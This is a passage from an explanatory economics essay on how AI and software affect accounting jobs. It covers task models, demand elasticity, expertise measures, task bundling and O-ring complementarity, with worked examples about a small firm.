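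This is good evidence against a pure supply shortage. It is less conclusive about software, because a firm that is reorganising its finance department may buy software and hire fewer accountants for the same reason. The paper also doesn't rule out a role for licensing or for the unpleasantness of the job. Two of its other results do fit the software explanation. The oldest quarter of accounting majors lost pay as software spending rose, and accounting majors who had also studied a technology subject gained.

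A shortage of experienced accountants and weak demand for junior ones can exist at once. When software does the junior work, starting pay falls, fewer students enter, and some years later firms can't find enough experienced people for the work that software doesn't do. There is little direct evidence on entry-level hiring. A summary of research from the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School reports that companies are hiring fewer people for traditional accounting work and more to automate it. It calls the effect on accounting jobs modest so far, with AI roles under 3 per cent of job postings in every area of accounting. The 2.0 per cent unemployment rate for accountants doesn't help much here, because the bureau classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the rate leaves out graduates who have never been hired as accountants.

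### Why the number of accountants grew

The popular answer is Sneider's, that analysis became cheap and so people bought more of it. The technology analyst Benedict Evans makes the same case in *Predicting AI job exposure*, pointing out that firms will run a valuation far more often now that it takes 30 seconds instead of a week. The effect on jobs depends heavily on how much more often. Suppose Marlow's accountant charges $40 an hour, and working out whether the firm can afford a second workshop takes her eight hours on paper and one hour on a spreadsheet. The price falls from $320 to $40. To keep her as busy as before, Marlow has to order eight of these calculations where it used to order one. If it orders four, she has half as much of this work as before, even though demand has quadrupled.

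Nobody has counted the calculations, so the evidence for this explanation is mostly the growth it is supposed to explain. That growth is also smaller than the story suggests. The number of accountants rose by about 53 per cent between 1980 and 2024, slightly less than the total number of workers did. The number of accountants fell by 11 per cent between 2014 and 2024, although Evans writes that it "kept going up" through a century of automation.

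Economic growth could explain the rise in the number of accountants without any contribution from spreadsheets, but only if something also kept software from replacing accountants as it replaced clerks. More firms need more tax returns and audits, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for accountants to follow the economy. Accountants kept their share of the workforce, but clerks did not, even though they worked in the same growing economy. If the number of clerks had kept pace with total employment since 1980, there would have been about 2.6 million of them in 2024 instead of 1.17 million.

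New rules are the explanation that can best be checked against dates. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It required managers of listed companies to assess their *internal controls*, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, and outside auditors to report on those controls too. For large companies, the auditors' requirement began only with financial years ending in late 2004. Evans says new requirements caused a one-off surge in CPA hiring, but doesn't name a law.

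The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey put the number of accountants at 1,639,000 in 2003, about half a million more than the 1980 census implies. Most of the long-run growth therefore came before Sarbanes-Oxley could have had much effect. The act may explain much of the later rise to 1.93 million in 2014. If its effect then wore off, that would help explain the fall since, but so would software. The comparison between 1980 and 2003 is rough because it joins a census to a smaller survey. New occupation codes in January 2003 also made a complete break with earlier figures, according to the Bureau's *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99*. The new codes probably do not account for the whole gap of half a million, but they could account for a good part of it.

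Some clerks could also have been relabelled as accountants without any change in their work. About 205,000 of the people counted as accountants in the 2024 survey have no bachelor's degree, although employers normally ask for one. If all of them were really clerks with a better title, growth in the number of accountants since 1980 would drop from 53 to about 34 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, and the 1980 figure must also have included accountants without degrees, so the true effect is likely much smaller.

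Offshoring is a poor explanation for the growth in the number of US accountants, because sending work abroad reduces that number. It may explain some of the 450,000 lost clerk jobs. If a company moves its invoice coding to Manila because labour is cheaper there, the US clerk count falls just as it would if software had done the coding. The occupation figures don't separate jobs lost to offshoring from jobs lost to software.

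These explanations are largely compatible with the idea that judgment is hard to automate. A bigger economy, a new law or cheaper forecasts create more accounting work, but none determines whether a person or a program does it. If software could have tested internal controls on its own in 2004, companies would presumably have wanted to buy it instead of hiring. The growth in the number of accountants is therefore evidence that something kept the work with people, but weaker evidence that it was the difficulty of automating judgment. Paper records that software couldn't read and the cost of setting up software also kept some of the work manual, and Sarbanes-Oxley requires an outside accounting firm to report on the controls however good a client's software is.

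The contrast between clerks and accountants is also less clear than the argument needs. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of clerks may have fallen simply because productivity rose until firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted, regardless of how much judgment the job took. And if Friedman and his co-authors are right, ordinary business software was already weakening demand for people with accounting degrees before 2020, years before AI could read an invoice and discuss it. A record of how accountants spent their hours in 1980 and how they spend them now would settle the matter. A count of job titles doesn't distinguish an accountant who spends her week on questions like Marlow's roof from one who spends it copying figures between two systems that don't connect.

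## How economists get from automated tasks to lost jobs

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks rather than job titles. In a *task model*, production requires a set of tasks, and firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses such a model to explain how a technology can make an industry more productive and still reduce what it pays its workers.

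### How a task goes to a machine

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks at Work*, state the rule as a comparison of costs. Suppose Marlow's bookkeeper earns $24 an hour and codes 120 payments in that time, so each one costs 20 cents. If software can code a payment for 5 cents, Marlow uses the software, and the bookkeeper would have to accept $6 an hour to match that cost. The accountant, at $40 an hour, needs half an hour to decide about the roof, which costs $20. Marlow wouldn't use a program that can't give a usable answer, however low its price, but would use one that could settle the question for $2. Under this rule, people keep judgment tasks only while machines do them badly or at a higher cost.

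Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange the tasks in a line, from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always 1. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. Automation moves I to the right. New work for people moves N to the right, and because the line keeps its length, an old task drops off the machine end. Output is then:

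Y = Π × [ Γ^(1/σ) × (A_L × L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Γ)^(1/σ) × (A_K × K)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Value added: what the industry produces, less the materials it buys |
| L, K | Quantity of labour; quantity of capital, meaning machines and software |
| A_L, A_K | How productive labour and capital are in the tasks they already do |
| Γ | Labour's part of the tasks, adjusted for differences in productivity. It rises with N and falls with I |
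| Π | The productivity gain from giving tasks to whoever does them more cheaply |
| σ | How easily one task can stand in for another |

If W is the wage and R the cost of renting capital, the industry's wage bill is W × L. It equals Y multiplied by labour's share of Y, which is:

Labour's share = 1 ÷ [ 1 + ((1 − Γ) ÷ Γ) × ((A_L ÷ W) × (R ÷ A_K))^(1−σ) ]

The part raised to the power 1 − σ is the cost of machine work relative to human work. If σ is 1, the exponent is zero, the cost comparison drops out, and labour's share is Γ, which then equals N − I. Acemoglu and Restrepo use an estimate of 0.8 for σ, so the simple case is a fair approximation.

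If machines do 30 per cent of the tasks in an industry with value added of $100 million, and σ is 1, workers get $70 million. When new software raises the machines' share of tasks to 40 per cent, labour's share of value added falls to 60 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *displacement effect*. But the software is cheaper than the labour it replaces, so the industry produces more, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. They call this the *productivity effect*. Value added has to reach about $117 million before the wage bill is back to $70 million.

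Whether automating tasks reduces jobs overall depends on how much the software saves. If software codes Marlow's 1,000 monthly payments for 19 cents each, Marlow saves $10 a month and its bookkeeper loses more than eight hours' work. At 1 cent each, the bookkeeper loses the same hours, but Marlow saves $190 and can spend it on something else that needs labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that save only a little "so-so", and argue that they threaten workers more than brilliant ones do. Automated customer service is one of their examples. By the same logic, an accounting AI that is only slightly cheaper than a clerk would be worse for workers as a whole than an excellent one.

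New tasks, such as the internal-control testing that Congress required after Enron, raise labour's share. If N rises from 1 to 1.1 while I stays at 0.4, labour's share returns to 70 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *reinstatement effect*. They get this result by assuming that people have the advantage in new tasks. They mention that machines are better at some new tasks, but leave those out.

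The formula gives the wage bill, not the number of jobs. In the example, the wage bill would fall by 14 per cent if value added didn't grow. That could mean 14 per cent fewer workers on the same pay, or the same number of workers on 14 per cent less pay. Which happens depends on how readily people leave an industry when its pay falls, and the model doesn't cover that.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effects for the American private sector.

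| US labour demand per person, per cent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Growth of the wage bill | 2.5 | 1.33 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that for forty years new tasks made up for those lost to automation, and then stopped doing so. The estimates are indirect because nobody counted the tasks. If labour's share of an industry's income fell by more than wages and capital costs could explain, they classed the difference as displacement, and if it rose by more, as reinstatement. Their method assumes competitive markets, so an industry whose firms gained the power to charge higher prices would also appear to have automated.

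Acemoglu and colleagues divided US workers into 500 groups by age, sex, race and whether they were born in the country, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups and its hours per adult by 8.2 per cent. A group that gained 10 per cent in new tasks had relative wages 8.5 per cent higher and worked 26 per cent more hours. These are comparisons between groups, so a group's relative wages could fall while its actual pay rose. In their model, sending a task abroad affects domestic workers exactly as automating it does.

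### Cheaper accounts, more clients

A forecast of jobs in a single occupation also depends on how much more customers will buy when the price falls. Suppose a bookkeeping practice has 100 clients, spends ten hours a month on each, and charges $40 an hour. Labour is its only cost. Software then cuts the hours by 60 per cent, and the practice cuts each client's monthly bill by the same proportion, from $400 to $160.

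*Demand elasticity*, written ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one per cent. Let a be the share of hours that the software removes, here 0.6. Hours per client and the price both fall to (1 − a) of what they were. If ε is the same at every price, the number of clients grows by a factor of (1 − a)^(−ε). Total employment is hours per client multiplied by the number of clients, so it changes by a factor of:

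(1 − a) × (1 − a)^(−ε) = (1 − a)^(1−ε)

| Demand elasticity | Clients (100 before) | Hours of work (1,000 before) | Employment multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 | 632 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 395 | 1,581 | 1.58 |

The same software removes more than a third of the jobs or increases them by more than half, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which a list of exposed tasks doesn't show. When the price of a spreadsheet calculation fell to an eighth, Marlow ordered four instead of one. Its elasticity of demand was two thirds, which is why its accountant lost work.

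Elasticity can also differ between services within one practice. Marlow needs only one tax return a year, however cheap returns become, but might want a cash forecast every week. Software that speeds up tax returns is therefore probably worse for employment than software that speeds up forecasts.

In practice labour is only part of the cost. If it makes up half of the $400, and rent, insurance and software licences make up the rest, a 60 per cent cut in hours lowers the price by only 30 per cent, to $280. If s is labour's share of the original cost, employment changes by a factor of (1 − a) × (1 − s × a)^(−ε). With s at 0.5, the three results in the table become 0.48, 0.57 and 0.68, so employment falls in every case. The elasticity would have to be about 2.6 to keep employment level. If the practice has to pay for the new software, or keeps some of the saving as profit, the price falls by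 less and the elasticity has to be higher still.

Restrepo's *Automation* (2023) gives a more general formula for a firm that automates when its competitors do not. The firm's employment changes, relative to theirs, by roughly (ε − σ) × g − d per cent, where g is the percentage gain in productivity, d is the percentage of labour's tasks that the machines take, and σ again measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If a firm automates 10 per cent of its workers' tasks, becomes 4 per cent more productive and has a σ of 0.8, it needs an elasticity ε of 3.3 for its employment to keep pace with its competitors'. A single firm may well have an elasticity that high, because it can take customers from its competitors. If an accounting firm adopts AI and hires more people, that is therefore weak evidence that AI creates accounting jobs, since the new clients may have come from firms that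 are now cutting staff.

For this reason, Restrepo thinks people put too much weight on demand elasticity when they ask what automation does to workers across the whole economy. The elasticity shows how work moves between firms and industries. Whether displaced workers end up worse off depends more on the size of the productivity gain and on how easily they can move to other tasks. But forecasting the number of bookkeeping clerks in 2035 still requires the elasticity.

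### Which tasks the software takes

In the models so far, losing a tenth of her tasks affects a worker the same way whichever tenth it is. Autor and Thompson argue that which tasks she loses matters a great deal, because workers do whole jobs and a job's hardest task determines who can get that job.

They rank tasks by the *expertise* needed to do them, on a scale from 0 to 1. A worker can do every task up to her own level and none above it. Each occupation combines some ranked tasks with some generic ones, such as boxing light goods, which anyone can do and which they assume no machine takes over. A worker produces nothing unless she does every task in her occupation that machines don't. Machines take over the ranked tasks in order, starting with those that need the least expertise.

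Suppose a bookkeeping job consists of matching payments to the bank statement, which requires expertise of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, explaining the payments that don't match, which requires 0.5, and filing paper, which is generic work that anyone can do. Workers' expertise is spread evenly along the scale, so half of all workers qualify. If software takes over the matching, clerks still have to explain the mismatches, so the same half qualify. Each clerk gets more done and the other half still can't do the job, so pay rises. If software also takes over the explaining, only the filing is left. Pay drops at once to the level of other generic work, and people move in from other generic jobs.

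In Autor and Thompson's lecture slides from March 2026, they apply this to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| Tasks that the occupation loses | Output per worker | Average expertise of what remains | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexpert | Up | Up | Level or down | Up |
| Expert | Up | Down | Up | Level or down |

Their examples are proofreaders and taxi drivers. Between 1980 and 2018 the number of US proofreaders fell by 60 per cent, while their hourly pay rose by 44 per cent, against 20 per cent for other workers. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by 249 per cent, and their pay by only 16 per cent. Spelling checkers took the easier part of a proofreader's job, and satellite navigation took the harder part of a taxi driver's. (Ride-hailing apps also let far more people drive for hire, so navigation doesn't deserve all the credit.)

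### Measuring expertise by counting words

To test the model on all occupations, Autor and Thompson used vocabulary to measure how much expertise each task requires. Specialists use short, precise words for things they mention constantly and other people rarely do. A word therefore suggests expertise if it is rare in general reading and appears in only a few subjects. "Elasticity" qualifies because a reader can guess from it that the subject is economics, whereas "pernicious" is also rare but appears in all sorts of writing.

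The word frequencies came from a 1995 guide to what Americans read at school and college. It scores words on a logarithmic scale, where "color" gets 61 and "luminance" gets 30.5 because it is almost a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson reversed the scale, so that a higher score means more expertise. They adjusted it with a list of 3,000 words that nine-year-olds know, so that a simple word like "mop" would not count as specialist vocabulary. Then they averaged the word scores in each task description, and the task scores in each occupation.

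This measure of expertise is crude, but it predicts pay. An occupation that scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher than another paid about 18 per cent more in 1980 and 36 per cent more in 2018. The measure fails for managers, because their task descriptions use vague phrases like "prepare plans". It also overrates work with obsolete machinery. According to Autor and Thompson's slides, operating punched-card sorters and collators scores 11.31, while monitoring the arrival and departure of aircraft scores only 4.15.

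Autor and Thompson next identified which tasks had disappeared. The Labor Department's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 edition of O*NET rarely describe the same task in the same words, so they used an AI model to turn each description into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. They treated two tasks as the same if their numbers were close enough, and chose the cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. File clerks, for example, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained one of entering data into computer systems. This gave them a record of the tasks that each of 303 occupations had lost, kept and gained, which they compared with census figures on pay and employment for 1980 and 2018.

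| Change in an occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 per cent | +3.3% | +14% |

All four estimates are at least two and a half times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. More tasks went with higher pay and more jobs, as in the task model. More expertise also went with higher pay, but with fewer jobs. Dropping inexpert tasks and adding expert ones both predicted higher pay. Nearly all the evidence on employment comes from tasks that occupations lost, and the estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to be much use.

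The pattern seems real but explains little of what happened to any particular occupation. The change in expertise alone accounts for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and 2.3 per cent of the variation in employment growth.

Causation could also run the other way, if rising pay leads employers to redesign jobs. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson used the fact that computers mostly took over routine tasks, which made up half of the tasks on the 1977 list and less than a third in 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would have changed if every routine task had vanished in 1977. This figure predicted later changes in pay well. Pay rose faster than elsewhere in occupations whose routine tasks were the easy part, and more slowly in those where they were the hard part.

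Autor and Thompson's measure predicted employment only after they dropped four occupations that had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and people who ran lathes and similar machines. The calculation had already left out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because the 1977 lists contained only routine tasks for them, which left no tasks to average. These exclusions are reasonable in a test of how surviving occupations change, but the seven missing occupations include some of the clearest cases of what people fear from AI. The model also can't describe a job that machines take over completely, because in the model every job includes some work that machines can't do.

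Another gap between the model and the data is that the model uses an occupation's hardest task to determine who can enter it, while the data measure the average expertise of its tasks. When software takes over matching payments, the average expertise of bookkeeping rises, but the hardest task stays the same, so just as many people qualify. In the model, the number of clerks therefore stays level and falls only relative to occupations that have lost their expert tasks, but the actual number fell by almost a third.

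That fall could mean that firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted, as Autor and Thompson concede, but their model excludes this possibility by assuming a demand elasticity above one. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 60 per cent cut in the hours needed for the same work removes 37 per cent of the jobs, however hard the remaining tasks are. But saturated demand doesn't explain why clerks' average pay rose faster than other people's, unless firms kept the better-paid clerks, which is consistent with the data. Most likely demand was saturated and the work also became harder, with saturated demand explaining most of the lost jobs and the harder work some of the extra pay.

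### Can a firm split the job up?

The two models make opposite assumptions about dividing work between people. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a firm can assign every task separately at no cost, so Marlow could hire a specialist for the half hour it takes to decide about the roof and a school-leaver to file the receipts. In Autor and Thompson's model, a machine can take one task out of a job, but the firm can't divide the remaining tasks between two people, so whoever decides about the roof also files the receipts. Autor and Thompson don't model why the tasks can't be divided, but they suggest that handing them back and forth would take too much communication.

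In accounting, punched cards separated coding from data entry, and the accounting packages of the 1990s recombined them. Marlow's bookkeeper codes most invoices but passes the roof invoice to an outside accountant, so that job is already partly divided.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, take a middle position, in which workers keep the whole job but can shift their time between its tasks. If software does all of one task, average exposure is the same as if it does a fifth of the work in each of five tasks, but the worker can put the time she saves into the other four. Using CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023, they found that an occupation's share of its firm's employment fell by about 14.5 per cent over five years for each standard deviation of extra average exposure. It rose by about 7.5 per cent for each standard deviation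 of extra concentration of that exposure in a few tasks. To isolate the effect of AI, they relied on the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that later happened to produce many AI graduates. Firms that adopted AI also grew, which made up for much of the loss. Business and financial occupations were still among the worst affected, and their share of employment fell by nearly 2 per cent over five years. Nearly all of the AI they studied predates chatbots, and most of it had far narrower uses.

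In Garicano, Li and Wu's *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), the cost of separating an occupation's tasks determines what happens to the occupation. A Princeton talk that discussed their work gave three reasons the cost may be high: people have to act at the same time, doing one task teaches a worker something she needs for another, or nobody can measure the result of one task alone. At least two of these apply to Marlow. A bookkeeper who codes the invoices every month knows which builder did the roof, and if the profit figure is wrong, it may be hard to tell whether the coding or the reconciliation caused the error.

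Even when firms can't easily split the most expert job in an office, the less expert job beneath it can disappear. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) treats the boundaries between jobs as something firms choose. A machine that anyone can operate through a standard interface tends to split a job, while a machine that needs its operator's knowledge of the case can widen one. If Marlow's outside accountant could run the bookkeeping software herself, with the supplier emails and the building survey in front of her, she would keep her work and take over what remained of the bookkeeper's.

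## O-ring complementarity: when one weak task spoils the whole

The calculations so far cover whether a machine can do a task and at what cost, but not how well. Quality matters most when one bad task lowers the value of the others. If Marlow fits a kitchen perfectly but botches the gas connection, the customer won't pay nine tenths of the price. Economists call this *O-ring complementarity*, and Gans and Goldfarb's claim that exposure averages overstate job loss depends on it.

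### Kremer's product of qualities

The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and broke apart shortly after launch in 1986 because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) used the disaster to introduce a model of production in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product.

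Kremer defines a worker's quality at a task, q, as the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, after she has done the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who always leaves a flaw that takes 5 per cent off the price. If each of n tasks has its own worker, and capital is left out, expected output is:

Output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

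B is output per worker when everyone does their task perfectly. If five tasks are each done at 0.9 quality, the product keeps only 59 per cent of its value, although average quality is 90 per cent.

To illustrate a bottleneck, Kremer halves the quality of two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 per cent, however many other tasks there are. If task qualities were added together instead, halving two of them would reduce output by 20 per cent in a five-task process and 5 per cent in a twenty-task one.

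Firms in this model can't make up for poor quality by hiring more workers, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Good workers are also worth more alongside other good workers. If four of five tasks have a quality of 0.9, raising the fifth from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.059 to the product of the qualities. If the other four are perfect, the same improvement adds 0.09, about 50% more. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at major law firms earn more than secretaries at local ones.

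Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes at length. He argued that when computers make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. But Kremer's reasoning also implies that the firm has more reason to find a better person for those steps. If software did four of a bookkeeper's five tasks almost perfectly, Marlow might want an accountant for the fifth.

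### Gans and Goldfarb's model

Kremer fixed each worker's quality in advance. Gans and Goldfarb instead give all the tasks to one worker with limited time, and let quality depend on how long she spends. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, walks through the model in this notation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of tasks in the job |
| h | The worker's total hours |
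| a | Quality she produces per hour spent on a task |
| θ | Quality of a machine at any task it takes over |
| r | Cost of a machine for one task |
| k | Number of tasks the firm gives to machines |

A task on which she spends two hours has quality 2a. Output is the product of all the qualities. Because the tasks are alike, she does best by dividing her time evenly, so without machines:

Output = (a × h ÷ n)^n

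When machines take k tasks, she spreads the same hours over the n − k that are left:

Output = θ^k × (a × h ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus mechanism*. Each remaining task gets more time, so its quality rises, and the improvement multiplies through everything else. Setting the two outputs equal gives the machine quality at which automation breaks even:

θ = (a × h ÷ n) × ((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k)

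The first bracket is the quality the worker achieved before. The rest of the expression is less than 1, so a machine somewhat worse than she was can still raise output.

Take five tasks, five hours, and quality equal to hours spent. Without machines she spends an hour on each task and output is 1.

| Tasks given to machines | Hours on each human task | Output if θ = 0.4 | Output if θ = 1 | Output if θ = 2 |
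|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 2.44 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.74 | 4.63 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 6.25 | 50 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.13 | 5 | 80 |
| 5 | – | 0.01 | 1 | 32 |

If machines do two tasks at quality 1, output is (5/3)³, or 4.63. At quality 0.4, output is 0.74, which is less than with no automation. Automating two tasks breaks even at a quality of about 0.46.

The table also shows how the return to automating one task depends on which others the firm has automated. At θ = 1, the first machine adds 1.44 to output, the second adds 2.19 and the third 1.62. The fourth reduces output by 1.25, because by then the worker has two and a half hours for each of her two remaining tasks and does them far better than a machine would. All five tasks are identical, so scoring them one at a time would give them all the same score.

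Once the machines have a price, adoption jumps. Suppose a unit of output sells for $100 and each machine costs $170. At a machine quality of 0.97, the firm has $100 left to pay its worker if it buys no machines, $67 if it buys one and $96 if it buys two, so it buys none. At 0.98, it would have $69 with one machine and $105 with two, so it goes straight from none to two. An observer who watched the machines improve to 0.97 would have seen no adoption and might not have expected the jump.

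Labour income can rise because an extra hour of the worker's time is worth more. In this model, that hour is worth (n − k) × output ÷ h, which is 1 before automation and 2.78 with two machines at quality 1. If the two machines have a quality of only 0.5, output rises to 1.16 but the value of an extra hour falls to 0.69, because there are fewer human tasks to spend it on. Output and the value of an extra hour both rise only if the machines' quality is above 0.6. Even then, the worker's pay depends on her bargaining position and on how many other people could do the remaining tasks.

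Machines would have to get much better before the firm lost nothing by automating everything. With four tasks automated, the worker puts all five hours into the last one, at quality 5, so a fifth machine raises output only if θ is above 5. (The firm would also save her wage, so it might replace her somewhat earlier.)

Her position near that point is precarious. The output the firm would lose by replacing her is θ⁴ × (5 − θ), which is 48 at a machine quality of 2, 256 at 4, and zero at 5. One reader of Imas's post drew the same lesson for white-collar workers, who become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) reaches a similar result for the whole economy, with demand for human work rising while some steps of a task still need people and falling once none do.

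### When more time doesn't improve the work

The example assumes, generously, that five hours on a task give five times the quality of one hour. Once Marlow's bookkeeper has explained the whole gap between the ledger and the bank statement, another four hours won't improve the explanation.

Suppose that human quality can't exceed 1.2. After two tasks go to machines of quality 1, the worker reaches that limit on her other three, and output is 1.2³, or 1.73, instead of 4.63 without the limit. Those three tasks take her 3.6 hours, leaving 1.4 hours unused. The break-even machine quality rises from 0.46 to 0.76, and full automation becomes worthwhile at a machine quality of 1.2 rather than 5.

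If the ceiling is 1, the focus mechanism disappears. Two machines of quality 1 leave output at 1, and the worker finishes in three hours. Whether the firm then sells more or employs fewer people depends, as usual, on demand elasticity.

Extra time also can't supply a missing fact, such as whether the workshop roof already leaked when Marlow bought it.

The remaining tasks can also get harder. Dutt's *How to AI?* gives the example of a process with two tasks, each at quality 0.5. AI raises one to 0.9, but the new workflow makes the other harder and its quality drops to 0.2. The sum of the two qualities rises from 1.0 to 1.1, but their product falls from 0.25 to 0.18, a loss of 28 per cent.

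Without a ceiling on quality, multiplication also lets good work in one task make up for terrible work in another. Four tasks at quality 2 and one at 0.2 give an output of 3.2, better than five tasks at quality 1. But accurate fuel coding doesn't make up for the wrong decision on a roof. Dutt points out that in some work, output is only as good as the worst task, which here would mean 0.2. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) presents a calculation by Jones and Tonetti for the whole economy that lies between those two cases. Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent.

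The product formula exaggerates how much a worker can gain from focusing on fewer tasks and understates the damage a single failure can do.

### What goes wrong with averages

When AI takes over two of the five tasks, an exposure index gives the job a score of 40 per cent. In Gans and Goldfarb's model the worker still puts in five hours, all on the other three tasks, so employment doesn't fall by 40 per cent. At 80 per cent exposure she still has the job, which disappears only when AI takes over the last task too. Job loss therefore doesn't rise in proportion to exposure, so Gans and Goldfarb expect the indices to overstate job loss.

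That conclusion depends on demand. With two machines at quality 1, each worker produces 4.63 times as much as before. If customers want no more than before, firms need only 22 per cent of their workers, and the 40 per cent reading was far too *low*.

Suppose the machines cost almost nothing, the price falls in proportion to the rise in output per worker, and customers value better output as they would more output. Employment then changes by a factor of 4.63^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity of demand. This factor is 0.6 when ε is two thirds, so the 40 per cent reading overstates job loss if ε is higher and understates it if ε is lower. An elasticity of two thirds is realistic, since Marlow's demand for spreadsheet calculations had exactly that value.

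Averages are still misleading because they leave out how many tasks must be automated before a firm can replace the worker. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million on automating a task. In one, it is the only task that people still do, so automating it saves the whole wage. In the other, 19 human tasks would remain and the worker would stay. The first firm has much more reason to spend the money. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score higher on exposure.

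Hampole and colleagues found that occupations did better when their exposure to AI was concentrated in a few tasks. This fits the O-ring argument, but it also fits their own simpler explanation, in which workers shift time to other tasks and the qualities of the tasks don't multiply.

### Which accounting tasks multiply

A ledger entry is much like Kremer's product. It is right only if the bookkeeper enters the right amount, picks the right account and puts the entry in the right period, which accountants call getting the *cut-off* right. If she gets each right 99 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 97 per cent of entries are right in every respect. Marlow would then have about 30 wrong entries in 1,000 transactions.

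Mistakes in different entries mostly add up rather than multiply. If the $80 fuel bill is posted to Rent, the wages figure is unaffected. Treating the whole ledger as one O-ring product would give absurd results. Even if each entry had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance of all 1,000 being right would be 37 per cent, and Marlow's books would be worthless in most months.

But choosing wrongly between a repair and an improvement for the $9,000 roof changes March's profit by $8,950, enough to mislead a bank considering a loan. An auditor looking for material misstatement can overlook a misplaced fuel bill but not an error this large. So a mistake in one of the few large judgments can spoil the accounts, unlike a mistake in one of the hundreds of small classifications.

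The harm from a cut-off mistake depends on the period the report covers. If Marlow recorded its whole insurance premium in March, its monthly expenses would be wrong, but the total for the policy's twelve months would be right. Cut-off should therefore matter a great deal to a lender who reads monthly reports and hardly at all to one who reads only the twelve-month total.

Reconciliation works against the O-ring pattern in Kremer's formula, where good work in one task makes good work elsewhere more valuable. Suppose the bookkeeper gets 2 per cent of cash entries wrong and reconciliation catches nine tenths of the mistakes, leaving 0.2 per cent. If she halves her mistakes, the final error rate falls by 0.1 percentage points, compared with a full point without reconciliation. Good checking makes her care less valuable because it partly substitutes for getting entries right the first time.

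Kremer has a variant for work done in stages, where people can spot a faulty item and stop. His example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. In this variant, firms put their best workers last because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. Accounting has a similar order, with clerks posting entries and accountants reviewing them, but an accountant who finds a wrong entry can usually correct it with another, whereas a spoiled canvas is lost.

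Work for different clients is also additive. A practice with 100 clients can automate one client's bookkeeping without affecting the other 99, much like Dutt's example of purely additive work, answering 100 separate emails.

The O-ring model therefore seems to describe the month-end close, and an accountant's judgments within it, better than it describes a clerk's daily coding. Crossing exposed tasks off a list may not be a bad way to forecast the clerk's job. Gans similarly thinks, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, that judgment can remain a bottleneck in professional services but that displacement in clerical work may be more direct. Dutt says more bluntly that without the drudgery, the accountant still has a job but the bookkeeping clerk has very little left.

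### When AI absorbs the bottleneck

A firm may automate a step even if a person does it better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. AI can do several neighbouring steps as a *chain*, and a person checks only the final result. Checking a long chain therefore takes about as much work as checking a short one, though a long chain is more likely to fail.

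Suppose software is right 98 per cent of the time when it posts Marlow's transactions, 90 per cent when it settles the awkward classifications, and 98 per cent when it drafts the monthly report. Each check takes the bookkeeper ten minutes, and the software starts again after a failure. If it does all three steps, it succeeds 86 per cent of the time, and her expected checking time is 11.6 minutes. If she does the awkward classifications herself in four minutes, she has to check the posting before and the report after, and her expected total rises to 24.4 minutes.

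She does that step in 4 minutes and the software takes 11, yet the firm saves time overall by letting the software do it. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a step can move to AI because of the steps next to it, even when people have the advantage in it.

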